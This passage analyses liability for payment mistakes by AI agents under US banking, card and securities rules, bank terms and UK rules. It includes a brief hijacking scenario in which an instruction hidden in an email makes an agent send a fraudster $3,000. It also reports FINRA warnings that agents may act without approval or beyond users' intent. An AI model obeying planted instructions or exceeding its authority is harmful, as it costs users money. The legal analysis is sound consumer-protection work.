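In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin considers the question largely settled for the bank transfer. A customer who hands over her login details is responsible for transfers made with them, unless she has told the bank that she has withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Under the separate state law on wire transfers, a payment generally binds the customer even if she never authorised it, provided that she and the bank agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

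Ruth is better protected if her agent pays by credit card. The Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably includes charges made by an agent that exceeds its instructions. But Ruth can still dispute a purchase if she didn't accept the goods or the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. She has a better chance if she refuses a $3,000 sofa at the door than if she keeps it for a month. If she wins, the shop bears the loss, even though it may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

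If the agent bought shares, Ruth can sell them. If the price has fallen by 4%, she loses $120 plus trading costs. She is worst off with crypto, because usually only the recipient can return the money. It is also unclear how far the federal rules on bank transfers apply to crypto, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

Whatever the payment method, she should act quickly. Kiplinger recommends contacting the bank, disputing the payment in writing, cutting off the agent's access and taking screenshots of the transactions.

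### When a US bank must refund a transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the detailed rules under it, cover most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the definition that Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* reproduces, a transfer is unauthorised only if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the customer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
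- The customer received no benefit from it.

The main exception applies when the customer has given someone an "access device", such as a debit card or PIN. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. In Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), "access device" includes a username and password.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal regulator responsible for these rules. Under its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person takes more than she agreed to. But if someone obtains the card through fraud or robbery, the transfer is unauthorised.

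Suppose a thief steals Ruth's debit card and takes $3,000. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR limits her loss to $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, but only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the extra loss. So if the thief took all $3,000 on the first day, she would still lose only $50 after waiting a week. If she leaves a fraudulent transfer on her statement unreported for more than 60 days, the caps don't cover what the thief takes after that.

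Carelessness doesn't raise these liability limits, even when a customer writes her PIN on her debit card, an example the CFPB gives. If that customer loses her card, she therefore has far more protection than Ruth has if she gives an agent her password and it misreads an instruction.

Telling the bank protects Ruth only from later transfers. Suppose she tells the agent at nine in the morning to stop but doesn't call the bank until noon. If the agent sends $3,000 at ten, the loss is probably still hers. She should call the bank at once to limit her liability, and change her password because the call doesn't necessarily stop the agent.

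### Is an AI agent a person?

The older text of Regulation E that Lexaris reproduces defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on how this applies to AI agents.

For an ordinary mistake, the answer may make little difference, because Ruth probably pays either way. If she uses Muse, a court could decide that she gave her password to Meta, which is an organisation, so the exception applies. If she runs OpenClaw on her own computer, a court could treat it as her tool, in which case only Ruth initiated the transfer.

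The answer matters much more if a fraudster hijacks the agent. Suppose he hides an instruction in an email that makes the agent send him $3,000. On one reading, the fraudster initiated the transfer without authority, so Ruth loses at most $50 if she reports it in time. On another, the agent initiated it with a password she had willingly shared, so she loses the full $3,000. The rule about access devices obtained by fraud doesn't clearly help her, because the fraudster never had the password.

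The Consumer Bankers Association raises the question of compromised agents but doesn't answer it. Goodwin's view that the law is largely settled therefore applies better to agents' mistakes than to hijacked agents. Regulators have privately indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to The National Law Review. Ruth does have one advantage in a dispute, because the bank must prove she authorised the transfer.

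She could also claim against the agent's supplier. Goodwin considers the outcome of this dispute less certain because it would depend on what she asked for, how the agent interpreted her request and what records exist. Suppose the agent books a flight that meets all her conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch a connection. She never specified a longer layover, but she could argue that any sensible assistant would have known she needed one.

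A customer could also claim that the agent is a defective product. But participants at a 2025 symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would bring small claims, since going to court is expensive and many online services' terms rule out class actions. A lawyer could easily cost Ruth more than the $3,000 she lost.

### What the banks' terms add

Some banks blocked outside agents in October 2026, while others changed who would bear the losses. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since 24 November, treat every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did, and show it if the bank asks, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove she had told her agent to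 stop but it carried on.

The basic rule is not entirely new. Wells Fargo's May 2026 terms already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had given access to their accounts, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". The requirement to keep proof is the bigger change, and it seems hard to justify. A customer can easily save an email to the bank, but she may have no good record of pressing a "disconnect" button in another company's app.

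Citi's terms make customers responsible for more kinds of loss. Customers are responsible for an outside agent's actions even if someone hacks it, but the terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Citi can test its own tools and fix their faults, which is an argument for treating them differently. The distinction also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's tools over a competitor's.

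From January 2027, JPMorgan will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Shops are adopting similar rules. Target's terms now treat purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

These contracts can give customers more protection than Regulation E requires, but not less. If a court decided that a hijacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, Citi couldn't use its terms to make Ruth bear the whole $3,000. But a customer who reads that she is responsible for everything may never file a claim, so the terms could save banks money even where a court wouldn't enforce them.

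### American Express's promise

American Express has promised to cover some agents' mistakes, but the protection hasn't started yet. The company announced it in April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under the conditions in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, a US cardholder will be able to claim if

- she used an agent registered with American Express
- the agent sent the company purchase instructions she had confirmed
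- the purchase departed from those instructions
- she first tried to return it, where possible.

American Express's refund would cover the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the agent's error. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering such protection, but it is premature to call the protection current. Intent Intelligence, the system for recording instructions, had no live integrations when it came out on 13 October, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

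Like Google's signed mandates, this system would record what Ruth had approved, such as a shop and a maximum price. But American Express also promises to pay when the purchase doesn't match what she approved.

Ruth's $3,000 mistake would be easy to prove, since she had approved only $300, and easy to prevent, because American Express could decline the charge. The promise is more useful for errors that are harder to spot at the checkout, such as a hotel booked for the wrong weekend. If she asked for something "really nice" and disliked what she got, the company may reject her claim because the instruction was subjective.

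American Express also intends to protect shops from having to refund purchases when the agent was at fault. According to *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Mușat, 2026), the company would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud. That would make liability for hijacked agents clearer on its own cards than Regulation E makes it for bank transfers.

### Why SIPC doesn't cover a bad trade

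In an article carried by Boston 25 News, Finder compared the terms of several US companies that let agents trade. All of the companies leave the risk of a bad investment with the customer.

| Product | The customer's responsibility | A feature that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's agent accounts | All risk from the agent's trades | Support staff can compare her instruction with what the agent did |
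| Public's agents | Judging the strategy and checking the instructions | She approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | She can test a strategy on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | All her trading activity | A separate account with limits on trade size |

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover an agent's mistakes, though some investors might expect it to. SIPC is a non-profit that protects customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including no more than $250,000 in cash. If Ruth's broker collapsed and her $3,000 of shares had disappeared, SIPC would try to restore them. It wouldn't compensate her if her agent bought the wrong shares through a solvent broker, because no assets would be missing. SIPC also doesn't cover falls in value or losses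 from bad advice.

This limit makes sense because if SIPC refunded losing trades, investors could take huge risks, keep the profits and pass on the losses. The argument is weaker when an agent confuses two similar company names and buys the wrong shares, since the customer never chose that risk. But to cover such mistakes, SIPC would have to investigate what each customer had told their agent, which is very different from finding missing assets.

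The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, identified agents as a new risk in its 2026 report. According to The Decoder, it warned that agents might act without approval, go beyond what their users intended, leak data or make decisions that people can't easily trace. It also warned that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial work, and that an agent trained towards a badly chosen goal could harm investors. FINRA recommends that brokers monitor agents' actions, add safeguards and decide where a person should be involved.

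FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, but FINRA didn't write them for an agent that a customer brings from another company. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator of investment markets, who is accountable when an agent makes the decision. It also asked whether a broker keeps its usual duties when an outside AI places the trade. Finder found no public reply.

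The CFPB is reconsidering its rule on access to account data, which could also affect bank customers. It sent a proposal to the White House budget office for review in August 2026. One open question is who can act as a customer's authorised representative. But the law behind the rule doesn't address who pays for agents' mistakes.

### What the UK does differently

British banks must refund many payments that fraudsters trick customers into authorising. The sending firm repays the customer and normally splits the cost equally with the receiving firm, up to a cap of £85,000, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). The US definition of an unauthorised payment excludes payments that customers send themselves, even if they send them because of a lie.

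The UK rule gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use, which neither Ruth nor her agent could do. But it covers only fraud, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent misread £300 as £3,000. It is less clear what should happen when a fraudster deceives the agent rather than its owner. Freshfields warns that a similar refund rule for agents could be expensive for payment firms, because agents can authorise large numbers of payments quickly. It suggests that firms should agree with agents' developers on how to share the losses.

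The UK Treasury has consulted on payments by agents. The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but its stricter rules for high-risk systems don't cover shopping agents, according to Chargeflow.

### Who should pay?

The simplest rule is that users should pay, because they choose the agent and its settings. If Ruth bears the loss, she has a good reason to give the agent access to only $500. But she can't retrain the model, and people miss many of the errors they are asked to catch. The rule is also harsh on users like Owen, because $3,000 is more than half his savings.

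It could also slow the adoption of agents. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act's limits on liability with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. If people think one misread number could cost them thousands of dollars, they may never let an agent pay for anything.

Developers can prevent mistakes for all their users at once. If a $1 million improvement prevented 1,000 mistakes a year costing $3,000 each, it would save users $3 million in the first year, but a developer that doesn't pay for mistakes has much less reason to make the improvement. But a developer that had to refund every disappointing purchase might make its agents refuse more tasks. The volunteers who contribute to an open-source program such as OpenClaw couldn't afford refunds, and they don't control which add-ons an owner installs. Developer liability works best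 when a commercial agent breaks a clear, recorded instruction.

Banks and brokers are better placed to spread the cost. If 1 in 1,000 customers lost $3,000 each year, full refunds would average $3 per customer. Banks can also delay suspicious transfers. But customers who never use agents would pay part of the bill, and banks that had to refund every mistake would have another reason to block outside agents.

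In the economic model in *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), users and developers invest too little in making agents useful if a bank or shop can block them whenever it likes. If users can connect any agent they want, developers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour guaranteed access only for agents that meet standards for security, record-keeping and user consent. Their simulations illustrate this argument but don't measure the effects on real companies. Their proposal could make refunds more affordable, since banks could refuse agents that didn't meet the standards.

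Shops usually pay when a customer wins a card dispute. A large shop can negotiate a contract that passes the cost to the agent's provider, but a small one often can't.

The fairest rule would probably depend on what caused the loss. Ruth should pay if she asked for "a good sofa" and dislikes the one she got. The developer should pay if she set a $300 limit and the agent ignored it. The bank should pay if it accepted a transfer after she told it to stop, or failed to stop an obvious fraud. Since the developer usually has the best records of what the agent did, it should have to produce them or lose the dispute.

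### How refunds change when an agent should ask

Refunds also affect how much freedom it makes sense to give an agent. Suppose Ruth's agent is about to book a non-refundable $3,000 holiday. A correct booking saves her $20 worth of time, but there is a 1% chance of a mistake that wastes the full price. Checking the booking would take $1 worth of her time and catch 90% of mistakes.

| What happens after a mistake | Her average result if the agent acts alone | Her average result if it asks |
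|---|---|---|
| No refund | −$10.20 | +$15.80 |
| A 50% chance of a refund of all but $50 | +$4.55 | +$17.28 |
| A certain refund of all but $50 | +$19.30 | +$18.75 |

If she were certain of a refund, she would do slightly better by letting the agent book without asking. But unless she is about 98% sure of it, she does better if the agent asks first. Few people could be that sure under today's terms, so an owner should usually set her agent's limits as if she will bear the loss herself.

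The mistake costs the same even when Ruth gets a refund. By skipping the check, she gains an average of 55 cents per booking, while whoever pays the refund loses an extra $26.55. She would have a reason to start checking again if her excess, the part of the loss she has to pay herself, were above the earlier threshold of about $111.

For someone who catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the excess would have to be above $735. An excess that high could leave Owen short of his rent and would still prevent few mistakes. It makes more sense to charge most of such users' losses to the developer, which would save an average of $15 per booking by cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5%.
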